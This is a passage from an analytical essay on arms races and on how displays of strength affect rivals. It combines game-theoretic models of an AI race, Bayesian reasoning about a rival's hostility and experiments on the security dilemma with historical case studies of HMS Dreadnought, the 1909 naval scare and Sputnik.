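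Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control must be to make a pause stable. Each of two states either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races, which makes it more likely to win but carries a 15% risk of disaster if it does. C is the cost of disaster relative to the value of a safe win. Suppose the winner takes everything, luck matters little and the states are level. Their formulas then give these results:

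- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

In this model, revealing a gap between two states can end a joint pause. Suppose C is 3. A state that is level with a pausing rival expects 0.50 from pausing and 0.33 from racing, so a joint pause can last. Now suppose both states learn that one is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both pause or both race. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. It now expects 0.15 from racing and 0.12 from pausing, so it races, while the leader still prefers to pause.

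By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a wide lead makes the race safe. The difference comes from luck and the all-or-nothing choice. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a distant laggard can still win by racing, and it gives up little because it had almost no chance of winning safely. A leader that wants to prove its superiority without provoking a gamble would need to know which model better describes its rival.

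*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) challenges the idea that a large enough disaster deters racing. In the simplest case, a disaster with harm D has probability p whichever state builds first. Building first is then worth the value of winning minus pD, and waiting is worth the value of losing minus pD. When the two are compared, pD cancels, however large D is. This holds only if the rival goes ahead anyway and runs the same risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, D does not cancel, because a state that pauses may still win, and win safely. The disagreement is therefore about whether one country's caution makes the world any safer when its rival is not cautious.

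### When competitors can respond to each other

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Roussel and colleagues, each side decides only once. A state that knows its rival's position can tell whether it would gain from cutting corners, but it cannot use that knowledge to reward restraint or punish cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up.

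In the model, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm is above it. The firms can race or keep pace with the threshold, which is called pacing here. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, the threshold rises at half the top development speed, and the risk above the threshold is constant. If that risk is below 0.5 per unit of time, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If it is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. If it is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

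Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay before each firm sees what the other has built. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival reacts. With the same values and a discount rate of 3, the firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about 0.6 units of time if the risk is 0.9, but only up to about 0.09 if the risk is 0.6. When the risk is very high, they can sustain pacing however long the delay is, although they may also end up racing if there is any delay at all.

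Transparency helps here because each firm slows down only if the other does, and transparency lets each firm check. The result assumes that the firms start level, know they are level and can respond quickly. It supports continuous monitoring more than a single dramatic demonstration, because a demonstration reveals a lead that already exists.

That lead is hard to measure in AI because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead. Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about the gap would make a pause easier to sustain, but they have not yet modeled this uncertainty.

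## How a display of strength is read as a sign of hostile intent

Governments have to infer how hostile a rival is, and a display of strength is part of their evidence. In most models of racing, by contrast, each side already knows how hostile the other is. Foreign officials learn from a missile test how far the missile flies, but they also learn that a government chose to build and fly it, and they ask what sort of government would do that. *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, by Booth and Wheeler, traces the dilemma to an uncertainty about others that exists in all human relations.

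### How much a display should raise suspicion

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is hostile, meaning that the rival would use superior strength against it. It expects hostile states to display their strength 80% of the time and peaceful ones 40% of the time, since peaceful states also test weapons and hold parades. Of 100 such rivals, 30 would be hostile, and 24 of those would stage a display. Of the 70 peaceful ones, 28 would. So 24 displays out of 52 come from hostile states:

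P(hostile | display) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24/0.52 ≈ 46%

The rival is still more likely to be peaceful than hostile, but the suspicion has grown by half. If there had been no display, the suspicion would have fallen to about 13%. The size of the change depends on how much more often hostile states stage displays than peaceful ones do. In the table, the initial suspicion stays at 30% and the chance that a hostile state stages a display stays at 80%.

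| How often peaceful states display strength | Suspicion after a display | Suspicion after no display |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 46% | 13% |
| 10% | 77% | 9% |

A commercial product release belongs near the top row. A company would want to sell its product whether or not its government was hostile, so the release should hardly change a rival's view of that government's intentions, though it may greatly change the rival's view of its strength. When a display changes both views, their effects on expected harm (probability times size) multiply. If the government in the first example also doubles its estimate of the harm its rival could do, the harm it expects roughly triples.

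Observers can easily misjudge how likely a peaceful state is to test a missile. One reason is the correspondence bias, the tendency to explain an action by the actor's lasting character and neglect the circumstances. Abbe (2026) reports in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for the US Army War College, that American observers are especially prone to this bias, while East Asian observers consider a wider range of causes. Someone who overlooks the reasons a peaceful state might have for a test is in effect putting its likelihood at 10% when it should be 40%, and arrives at a 77% suspicion that the state is hostile.

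A government that stages a display tends to underestimate how suspicious its rival already is, which is the spiral model's failure of empathy. If the rival's suspicion really were 1%, the display in the first example would raise it only to 2%, but if it were 60%, the display would raise it to 75%. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) found a similar gap in three controlled experiments on showing resolve. Players with more resolve were more likely to pay to signal it, but the players who received the signals did not back down as the senders expected.

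A display may also make the government that stages it more fearful. *The Damocles Delusion* argues that people who feel their state is powerful see more threats, because a sense of power leads them to rely on gut feeling. Its evidence comes from experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and Cold War texts by American officials. If the argument is right, a successful test could raise suspicion on both sides.

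### Why fear that the other side will arm is a reason to arm

Even if a government sees a 46% chance that its rival is hostile, it need not change what it does. With the Stag Hunt payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a state does best to hold back as long as it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If every peaceful rival holds back, the chance of that is still 54% after the display. But if one peaceful rival in ten arms out of fear, the chance falls to 48%, and the state should arm. Before the display, the chance would have been 63% even with the fearful rivals, so the state should have held back.

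The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström took this reasoning to its conclusion in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). In their game, which Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) summarise in *Arms Races and Conflict*, two players each decide whether to arm, and each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. Some players would arm regardless of what they expected the other to do. Baliga and Sjöström show that even a small chance of meeting such a player can make arming by both sides the only equilibrium.

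Some invented numbers make the steps visible. Let the cost of arming, c, lie anywhere between 0 and 10 with equal probability. Mutual restraint is worth 0, arming alone brings a gain of 1 before the cost, and being unarmed against an armed rival brings a loss of 12. If both arm, each just pays its cost. A player that puts the chance of its rival arming at p expects (1 − p) − c from arming and −12p from holding back, so it arms if

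c < 1 + 11p

Players arm in any case if their cost of arming is below 1, which is true of 10% of them. The other 90% would hold back if they were sure that the other player would too. But they know that p, the probability that the other player arms, is at least 0.1, so everyone with a cost below 2.1 arms. This brings the share who arm to 21%, which raises the cut-off to 3.31. The share then rises to 33%, 46%, 61%, 77% and 95%, until everyone arms.

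Most of the states in this chain are not hostile, and none has misjudged anything. Each arms because its rival might be arming, perhaps for the same reason. A display that slightly raises the number of states thought to be hostile can therefore raise the number that arm by much more.

### When defence is stronger than attack

The chain above depends on a loss of 12 for being caught unarmed. If that loss is only 6, a player arms when c is below 1 + 5p. The share that arms then grows from 10% to 15%, then to 17.5%, and settles at 20%. Most players can hold off on arming because being caught unarmed will not ruin them.

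Strong defences lower that loss. Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and proposed asking how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If that amount is k dollars and all forces can both attack and defend, a state with forces x is safe from a rival with forces y when x is at least ky, and the rival is safe when y is at least kx. Both conditions can hold only if k is 1 or less. If k is 2, each side needs twice what the other has, so no pair of budgets makes both safe. If k is one half, both are safe as long as neither has more than twice the other's forces, so a state need not respond immediately when its rival adds battalions.

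The second condition in Jervis's argument is that others can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Suppose that peaceful states build border fortifications 80% of the time, and hostile states, which would rather spend the money on conquest, only 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, new fortifications lower a 30% suspicion that the builder is hostile to about 10%. If the rival builds landing craft instead, which a peaceful state would have little reason to want, suspicion may rise to the 77% in the table's last row. When arms can be told apart in this way, a state that wants only safety can protect itself without causing alarm, and its neighbours get some warning of an aggressor. The worst case is when attack is stronger than defence and offensive and defensive arms look alike, because peaceful states must then buy what an aggressor would buy.

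Weapons are seldom clearly offensive or defensive. Jervis quoted Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat in the disarmament talks between the world wars, as saying that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Software is even harder to classify. A program that finds flaws in code helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to break in. This ambiguity mattered when China reacted to Claude Mythos.

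Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, apply the first condition to capabilities revealed in battle. They judge it likely that smaller wars will speed up military competition in AI, because the wars demonstrate what the technology can do and help it spread. This judgement doesn't cover how large the effect would be. In their view, whether it also makes war between great powers more likely depends partly on whether the new technology favours attack or defence.

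### When people try to see the other side's view

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, found that imagining the other side's position changed which policies people preferred, often moving them towards escalation. They ran parallel survey experiments on the public in China and the United States to test whether taking the other side's perspective eases the security dilemma, in which peaceful states can frighten each other because neither sees how it looks from outside. Respondents in both countries showed the kind of thinking the dilemma describes, and Chinese respondents showed more of it.

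The researchers conclude that perspective-taking can backfire when people see a threat to their identity or goals. This is plausible, since an American who already believes that China means to drive the United States out of Asia will probably imagine exactly that plan when taking the perspective of a Chinese planner. The exercise makes the feared plan more vivid without adding any evidence against it. Abbe recommends "perspective seeking", the monograph's term for gathering information that could show one's assumptions about the rival to be wrong.

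Initial suspicion may matter more than style of thought in explaining the national difference. Abbe reports that East Asians are generally more flexible than Americans in adopting another person's point of view, so one might have expected less security-dilemma thinking in China. But Abbe also notes that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China.

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested other remedies in surveys in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about one of several facts that scholars expect to reduce fear: that offensive and defensive arms can be told apart, that the two economies depend on each other, that nuclear weapons exist, or that the dilemma affects both sides. None of these prompts readily lowered the sense of threat. This counts against the hope that explaining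 the dilemma will resolve it. It is a weaker test of Jervis's argument about weapons, because a survey prompt does not change how easily a country can defend itself.

### An arms race in the laboratory

Abbink and colleagues observed what people did with their own money instead of surveying their preferences. They paired 228 undergraduates at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between A$1.70 and A$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" (called a "token" in the instructions) for A$1. In any round, a player could also pay A$1.50 to strike. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost everything earned so far and 90% of later earnings, and could never strike back. If the two had equal numbers, a strike ruined both, and if the striker had fewer, it ruined only the striker.

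Because striking brought no prize, players who cared only about money, and knew this of each other, would never have struck in the last round. They would then have had no reason to buy a rocket in the round before, and so on back to the start. The students behaved quite differently.

| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
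| Each sees the other's rockets | 29 | 45% | A$7.22 |
| Rockets hidden | 29 | 10% | A$7.60 |
| Visible, one player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% | A$2.43 |
| The same, with a chance to trade | 26 | 27% | A$3.27 |

Visible strength deterred attacks less than hidden strength, because players could see when it was safe to attack. In 17 of the pairs with visible rockets, one player got ahead at some point, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them at the first opportunity. One player also got ahead in 16 of the pairs with hidden rockets, but neither player knew it, and all 16 pairs stayed at peace.

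Players spent about the same on average whether or not they could see each other's rockets, but when they could, strikes ended many races early. In pairs that stayed at peace, players spent A$10.38 when rockets were visible and A$7.96 when they were hidden. That suggests visibility encourages arming, though the peaceful pairs may have differed from the rest. When asked afterwards why they had bought rockets, 82% of the buyers in these two versions cited safety, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to strike. A player who could see only the rockets could not tell these motives apart.

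When one player started ahead, strikes seemed more likely if the lead was small, but the evidence is much weaker once first-round strikes are excluded. Of the 21 strikes, 15 came when the players were half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. This resembles the finding from patent races that narrow leads are the most fiercely contested. However, nine of the strikes came in the first round, when the gap was always half a rocket. Of the remaining 12, six came at that gap, the narrowest, and six at wider ones.

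Trade helped more clearly. In that version, the players could also bargain each round over A$7, and a strike would end the bargaining. They nearly always agreed, usually on an equal split, and strikes fell from 70% of pairs to 27%. The players still bought about as many rockets as before.

The rules also let a player with even the smallest lead destroy the other at no risk, as if a country with one extra missile could disarm its enemy completely. The experiment is therefore most informative about technologies whose owners believe a small lead would be decisive. Where the weaker side can hide enough of its forces to hit back, an attack is risky even for a side that can see it is ahead.

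### Playing out a race for AI

Role-playing games lack this kind of control but have a more realistic setting. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies trying to build AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects what three senior facilitators learned from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent expert in eliciting judgements led the process of collecting these lessons.

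Companies in the games usually sided with their own government, forming two national blocs. The bloc that was losing often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Stealing secrets was among the most common moves, so rivals learned of capabilities whether or not their owners chose to show them. Teams agreed to slow down and work on safety, but they had trouble trusting each other, and deception was common. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. Over the years, the facilitators became more worried that a race for AI could lead directly to war.

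Players who take a rival's capability as evidence of what the rival will do with it would be expected to attack a leader before it can use its advantage, but we cannot tell from the games whether this was why players attacked. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report recurring patterns as the facilitators remember them, and had no comparison games in which teams could not see each other's progress. The exercise also starts from conditions that resemble a race, and one of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so the fact that players raced tells us little. Their frequent failure to stop, even when they had agreed to, is more informative.

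### From students and role-players to governments

In a survey of experiments on conflict, Abbink writes that laboratory researchers can change one factor and hold all others constant, but that the artificial setting may make their results a poor guide to the world outside. The Monash students were strangers who could not talk and had no spies or allies, and they took home A$31.50 on average. Their behaviour shows that fear can lead people to arm and attack when there is nothing to win. It does not show how often governments would do the same, so the 45% is not an estimate of the risk of war. Abbink and colleagues suggest that leaders with expert advisers might come closer to the peaceful solution that theory predicts, but add that even small doubts about the other side's rationality could upset it.

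Public opinion can limit the leaders who decide on missiles. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2018) reports a 2015 survey experiment in China that tested ways for a leader to justify a concession in a territorial dispute. Most justifications, such as accepting United Nations mediation, raised approval above the level for an unexplained concession. Approval fell below that level when the leader backed down in the face of American military threats. A display of strength meant to make a rival yield can therefore make it politically harder for the rival's leaders to do so.

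Some evidence suggests that political elites think much like everyone else. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both elites and the public, and found that political scientists overstate the difference between them. This makes it harder to dismiss a survey because its respondents hold no office. The finding does not account for all the other differences between answering a questionnaire and making a decision, such as access to secret intelligence, advice from the armed services and responsibility for the result.

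Governments also have more time to think than a student in an experiment, at least outside a crisis. *Shooting from the Hip* (Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer) found that quick, intuitive judgement favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. Group discussion is a less reliable safeguard. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) found in three large experiments that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour conflict, including the tendency to see others' acts as intentional.

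Groups may also be slower to change their minds. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) reports a further experiment in which groups and individuals judged how resolved an adversary was. The groups began with higher estimates and revised them less when they received new information. The experiment concerned resolve, not hostility, but if groups judge hostility in the same way, a cabinet that has taken a rival's first display as a threat will give too little weight to the rival's later attempts to reassure it.

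## How HMS Dreadnought reopened a naval race by making older ships obsolete

A navy can lose ground without losing a ship, because a better design lowers the value of everything built before it. In most models of races, by contrast, competitors keep the ground they have gained. Britain lost ground this way in December 1906, when it put the battleship HMS Dreadnought into service. According to *Dreadnought*, a magazine article in The National Interest, Britain had until then led foreign navies by 25 first-class battleships, but it led by only one in the new class.

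### What was new about the ship

The last British battleships of the older type, the Lord Nelson class, had four 12-inch guns and a large battery of smaller ones. Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns, plus only light guns for use against torpedo boats. It was also the first battleship with steam turbines, which gave it a speed of 21 knots, about two knots more than the German battleships then under construction. It could therefore choose the range at which to fight, and at long range it had two and a half times as many effective guns as the Lord Nelson class. Using one size of heavy gun also simplified ammunition supply.

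Older battleships still had some value. Both navies kept them for years, and Germany took several to the Battle of Jutland in 1916. But governments and newspapers came to measure naval strength by the number of dreadnoughts, as they called all battleships of the new type, and often counted little else.

### How a better ship can cancel a lead

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed Germany's naval building, wanted a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's. He expected such a fleet to have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and so to make Britain accept Germany as an equal empire (Dirk Bönker, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, 1914-1918-online, 2015). By the plan's calculations, Britain would need at least 90 battleships to be sure of defeating 60 German ones, and Tirpitz thought it could neither pay for nor crew that many (Seligmann, *Was the Anglo-German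 Naval Race a Mirage?*, 2016).

A partly invented example shows what a new type of ship does to such a plan. Suppose that Britain starts with 45 battleships and Germany with 20, and that neither scraps any. Britain adds four a year, the number of large armoured ships that the Admiralty, its naval ministry, considered necessary in 1905. Germany adds three, as its 1906 law provided. Let w be the value of an old ship as a fraction of a new one. Germany reaches two thirds of British strength after t years, when

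(20w + 3t) / (45w + 4t) = 2/3, and therefore t = 30w

Germany needs 30 years if old ships keep their full value, and 15 if they lose half of it. If they lose all of it, Germany has three quarters of Britain's strength from the first year, although it is building no faster.

The new design makes the leader's existing ships obsolete but leaves its shipyards and tax revenue intact. If Britain in this example starts building five ships a year, Germany's share can never pass 60%, however little the old ships are worth. A rich leader can restore its lead, but it has to pay for it a second time. The challenger's best time to build faster is just after the change, before the leader does the same. This fits the finding from patent races that competitors try hardest when they are nearly level.

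### What Fisher showed and what he hid

Admiral Sir John Fisher, the First Sea Lord and professional head of the Royal Navy, made a display of how fast the ship was built. Portsmouth dockyard laid the keel in October 1905 and had the ship in service 14 months later, when a large warship normally took two years. Ross (2010), in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, suggests that Fisher hoped this speed would shock rivals into hesitating over their own programmes. Any rival that copied the ship would know that Britain could build more of them faster.

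Part of the display was staged. Sir William White, a former head of British warship design, argued in April 1906 that the dockyard could have kept to its timetable only by using parts the navy had ordered for other ships under earlier budgets. He thought the official cost of £1.68 million was much too low and that no yard could repeat the pace. Fisher also kept the design secret to a degree White called unprecedented. White objected that nobody could hide such a large ship from professionals, so foreign navies would learn what they needed while the British public had to guess.

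Fisher had reasons to build the ship besides impressing Germany. In a policy summary of January 1907, he treated value for money as the ship's main advantage, according to Navy General Board, a naval history website. Ross argues that Dreadnought was largely a demonstration for doubters at home. Fisher wanted submarines to guard British waters and battlecruisers, which were as heavily armed as battleships but faster and more lightly armoured, to protect the empire and its trade. He first had to prove that turbines and a uniform set of heavy guns worked in a large warship.

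On Ross's account, the demonstration worked too well. The first battlecruiser was not ready for trials until autumn 1908, two years after Dreadnought. By then the public had fixed on battleships, and a committee of Fisher's supporters had recommended building more. Fisher had thus helped commit Britain to competing in a type of ship he privately hoped to replace.

British threats also shaped how Germany saw the ship. In *Sir John Fisher and the policy of strategic deterrence, 1904-1908* (2015), Dunley argues that Fisher deliberately spread talk of destroying the German fleet in harbour at Kiel, much as Britain had attacked Copenhagen in 1807 to keep Denmark's fleet out of French hands. Fisher sent the Channel Fleet into the Baltic in 1905, and German leaders took the danger seriously. During the Moroccan crisis of 1906, the Kaiser accepted French demands partly because he thought his navy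 was in no condition to fight. Dunley counts this as a success for deterrence.

But the same fear also encouraged Germany to build more ships. In February 1905 a junior minister at the Admiralty said publicly that the navy would strike before the other side had read of the declaration of war. The Kaiser told the British ambassador that he would probably now face demands to expand the German fleet. Germany's naval weakness kept it from fighting but was also a good argument for more ships, so Fisher's threats could deter an attack without dissuading Germany from competing. Because the threats and the new ship came so close together, their effects are hard to separate.

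### How Germany and Britain responded

Germany was already building a large fleet before Dreadnought, so the ship can explain only what it added to its plans.

| Year | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Naval law plans 38 battleships, twice as many as the law of 1898 | Aims to match the next two navies combined |
| 1906 | Amendment keeps to three large ships a year, now of the new type | Cuts its planned orders from four large ships to three |
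| 1908 | Amendment provides for four large ships a year for four years | Orders two |
| 1909 | Officially orders ships that it had promised to builders months earlier | Orders eight |
| 1914 | 26 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers built or under construction | 45 built or under construction |

Germany hesitated at first. It began its first four dreadnoughts, the Nassau class, in 1907, and none entered service until 1909, almost three years after the British ship. They were about 43% heavier than the previous German class and, at nearly 27 metres across, too wide for the locks of the Kiel Canal, which let the fleet move between the Baltic and the North Sea without sailing round Denmark. Germany had to enlarge its docks and the canal, which didn't reopen until June 1914. Fisher later boasted of having forced this expense on Germany, but it didn't stop the programme.

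German law helped Tirpitz exploit the change. It fixed the number of ships and their replacement age, but did not limit their size. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, describes how Germany replaced eight coastal defence ships of 3,500 tons with dreadnoughts of more than 22,000 tons. Tirpitz also cut the replacement age from 25 years to 20. He could therefore make the fleet much stronger while adding few ships to the total approved by the Reichstag, the German parliament.

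Germany's increase of 1908 is hard to explain as a reaction to British building, which was slowing. Britain had ordered four large ships under its 1905 budget, then three, and only two in 1908. It had also proposed limits on arms at the Hague conference of 1907. The example above suggests that Germany sped up because, with the old ships discounted, each extra dreadnought brought it much closer to two thirds of British strength than it would have in 1900. British restraint may have made the opportunity look even better.

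### The scare of 1909

Britain's loss of its old lead also explains much of the panic that followed. According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, the Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers by the spring of 1912. New reports suggested 17 and possibly 21, against 18 for Britain. That comparison left out every older battleship. If people had still counted those, a few more German ships could hardly have seemed to threaten British control of the North Sea.

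The Admiralty had known for some time that Germany could build quickly. In 1906 the British naval attaché in Berlin, Philip Dumas, reported that six German yards could each finish a battleship in two years. The heavy guns and their mountings took the longest to make, so British officers also watched the arms manufacturer Krupp, which was building huge new workshops. In July 1908 the director of naval intelligence, Edmond Slade, concluded that Germany could soon start eight or nine battleships a year, compared with the six that the Admiralty estimated for Britain.

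None of this caused much alarm until Britain saw evidence that Germany meant to use its yards at full capacity. From October 1908 the new attaché, Herbert Heath, reported that builders had received contracts for ships that Germany was not due to order until the following April. Trevor Dawson, a director of the British arms company Vickers, went to check. When the Schichau shipyard in Danzig refused to admit him, he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship.

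The reports were accurate, but the Admiralty drew the wrong conclusion from them. In March 1909 Tirpitz admitted that he had promised two contracts early. He said he did it to get a better price, and that one yard had started work to avoid dismissing men. Neither ship entered service early. German yards needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, because the navy kept changing its designs and armour suppliers delivered late. The Admiralty had good information about Germany's workshops but very little about these delays. By spring 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts, three fewer than originally forecast.

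British officers disbelieved Tirpitz because he had always denied ordering ships ahead of schedule. Fisher wrote that Britain must have "a large margin against lying". When the Schichau yard turned Heath away, Heath took this as a sign that it was hiding its progress. If White was right, Fisher had himself gathered parts in advance to finish Dreadnought in half the usual time, so his officers had reason to think that Germany could do the same.

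Seligmann rejects the old suspicion that the Admiralty invented the danger to get money. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, had a record of opposing military spending and risked his career by asking for more, and the sea lords threatened to resign. Seligmann considers three reasons they might have assumed the worst. He thinks simple paranoia unlikely, because many of them were calculating people. Some of them already distrusted Germany and may have seen what they expected to see, but he thinks it more likely that they were being prudent, because underestimating the danger could have lost Britain control of the sea.

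The Conservative opposition demanded eight new ships under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". David Lloyd George, the finance minister, and Winston Churchill led the resistance in the cabinet, but Britain ordered all eight. Lloyd George proposed new taxes in the People's Budget to help pay for the ships and for old-age pensions.

### Whether the type was coming anyway

Others had proposed all-big-gun battleships before Fisher had Dreadnought built. In 1903 the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a plan for a battleship with twelve 12-inch guns, and an American naval officer, Homer Poundstone, proposed one with twelve 11-inch guns. The United States and Japan were working on such ships by 1905. Arthur Marder, whose history of Fisher's navy long framed the debate, saw Dreadnought as Britain's answer to a change already under way. Charles Fairbanks disagreed, and traced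 the ship to Fisher's wish to save money and improve gunnery by reducing the number of gun types.

John Brooks made the strongest case against Fisher in *Dreadnought: Blunder, or Stroke of Genius?* (2007). Britain had usually let other countries risk radical innovation, then used its superior shipyards to overtake them. In Brooks's view, Britain could have safely kept improving the older type, which would have delayed the next round of building. Instead, it moved first and built a ship that Germany had to respond to.

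Ross replies that improved Lord Nelsons would have looked just as outdated beside the new battlecruisers, which Britain had already ordered. That reply is weak because Fisher also chose the battlecruisers, and Brooks criticises the whole policy. Ross argues more convincingly that British yards depended on steady orders to keep their workers and equipment, so the Admiralty could not have just stopped buying battleships until another navy acted.

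Settling the disagreement depends on how soon another navy would have built such a ship. If the United States or Japan had been about to build one, Britain's old battleships would have lost their value anyway, and it was better off with a head start. If a rival's ship was still several years away, Fisher gave up a large lead in older battleships early for a small lead in new ones. The foreign designs make a long delay unlikely. But neither the United States nor Japan was building its fleet to fight Britain in the North Sea, and Germany might have been slower to follow them than to follow the Royal Navy. Fisher probably brought the change forward by a few years at most.

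### Whether Germany was the target

If Fisher did not build Dreadnought with Germany in mind, it makes little sense to call the ship a failed attempt to dissuade Germany. Marder thought the Admiralty had identified Germany as the main threat before Fisher took office. Revisionist historians challenged him from the late 1980s. Jon Sumida stressed the limits on British spending. Nicholas Lambert argued that Fisher planned to use submarines and torpedo craft to defend Britain, and battlecruisers to protect its trade. Both thought France and Russia worried the Admiralty more than Germany did, at least until 1906.

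Seligmann has answered them in several works, including *New Weapons for New Targets* (2008), which connects the building of Dreadnought with the threat from Germany. *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906* shows that British intelligence thought poorly of both older rivals. Attachés reported worn-out Russian ships, corrupt dockyards and French building plans that changed with every minister. In 1901 the director of naval intelligence hoped the Russian Black Sea fleet would come out and fight, because he was sure Britain would destroy it. Seligmann's essay in Morgan-Owen's collection *Jutland, History, and the First World War* (2017) adds that in 1903 Britain was building 22 armoured cruisers, against ten in France and none in Russia.

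The two sides also disagree about method. In *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory*, Seligmann accuses the revisionists of dismissing inconvenient documents as a smokescreen and claiming that missing ones were deliberately destroyed. If they argue that way, no document could prove them wrong. But a low opinion of the French and Russian fleets does not prove that Germany determined Dreadnought's design. Bönker, writing after much of this exchange, still holds that other threats and financial limits drove British policy until well after 1906, and that Germany became the main concern by 1908.

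Fisher probably had several aims, and deterring Germany was one of them. German planners had little reason to care how much each aim mattered to him, because Dreadnought reduced the value of older fleets just as much whether he wanted it to save money, impress British politicians or frighten Germany.

### Whether the display failed or succeeded late

The encyclopedia entry *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016) records that critics at the time and since have faulted Fisher for throwing away Britain's advantage in older battleships. The damage was limited when measured against the German plans of 1900, since Germany's rate was already three large ships a year. The German law of 1908 added one a year for four years, and each ship was much larger and more expensive than Tirpitz had first intended. Britain had to match the extra ships and also rebuild its lead.

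It largely succeeded. By August 1914 Germany had 58% as many dreadnoughts and battlecruisers as Britain, built or under construction. Tirpitz had 26 ships and needed 30 to meet his target. Britain's lead was 19 ships, while The National Interest puts the 1906 lead at 25 older battleships. The two counts cover different kinds of ships, but Britain seems to have spent eight years and a great deal of money getting back roughly to where it started.

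Dreadnought may have affected Germany mainly through its successors. Tirpitz wanted to compete in numbers, which suited a fixed building law. As Seligmann points out, the Royal Navy also competed in quality, and kept making its ships bigger, faster and better armed. Within five years, new battleships outclassed Dreadnought. Each improvement devalued existing British ships as well as German ones, but it also increased the cost of staying in the race, and Britain could raise money more easily than Germany. A leader with a large stock of weapons and little money would gain nothing from this strategy.

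Germany therefore fell behind, but it is hard to attribute this to the display of Dreadnought in 1906, because Germany increased its building rate two years later, when British orders were low. Its position became hopeless only after Britain ordered eight ships in one year and raised taxes to pay for its fleet. Unlike a single fast battleship, those decisions showed how much Britain was willing to spend.

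Pressures at home and on land also slowed German shipbuilding. The 1908 law had already scheduled a drop to two ships a year after 1911. The government struggled to find new revenue, and critics argued that a country between France and Russia should spend its money on soldiers. The army received priority from 1912, and the Reichstag approved a large expansion of it in 1913. These pressures would have existed even if Fisher had never built Dreadnought, but the higher cost of each ship made them harder to resist.

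Bönker judges that Britain had won the race almost as soon as it began, and that clear-headed observers in both countries saw this at once. Tirpitz, who did not, obtained another naval law in 1912 and blocked every agreement with Britain, including the one that Britain's war minister, Richard Haldane, explored in Berlin that February. German naval leaders were still struggling to admit defeat in the race when the war began.

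## How Sputnik and the missile gap turned alarm at home into an arms build-up

Domestic politics slowed Germany's response to Dreadnought but sped up the American response to Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union put into orbit in October 1957. American spending on missiles, space and science then rose by more than President Dwight Eisenhower thought necessary. Commentators still call a foreign success that spurs a country to act a "Sputnik moment", and they applied the label to DeepSeek's R1 in 2025.

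### From a missile test to a failed launch

The Soviet Union displayed its new rocket three times in ten weeks. On 26 August 1957 its news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. On 4 October a rocket of the same type launched Sputnik, a polished 184-pound metal sphere with a radio signal that was easy to pick up from the ground. Sputnik II, launched on 3 November, weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog named Laika.

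A satellite was harmless in itself, but a rocket that could launch one might also reach an American city. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, emphasized this in an interview that appeared five days after the first launch, arguing that if the United States had an ICBM, it would have launched its own satellite.

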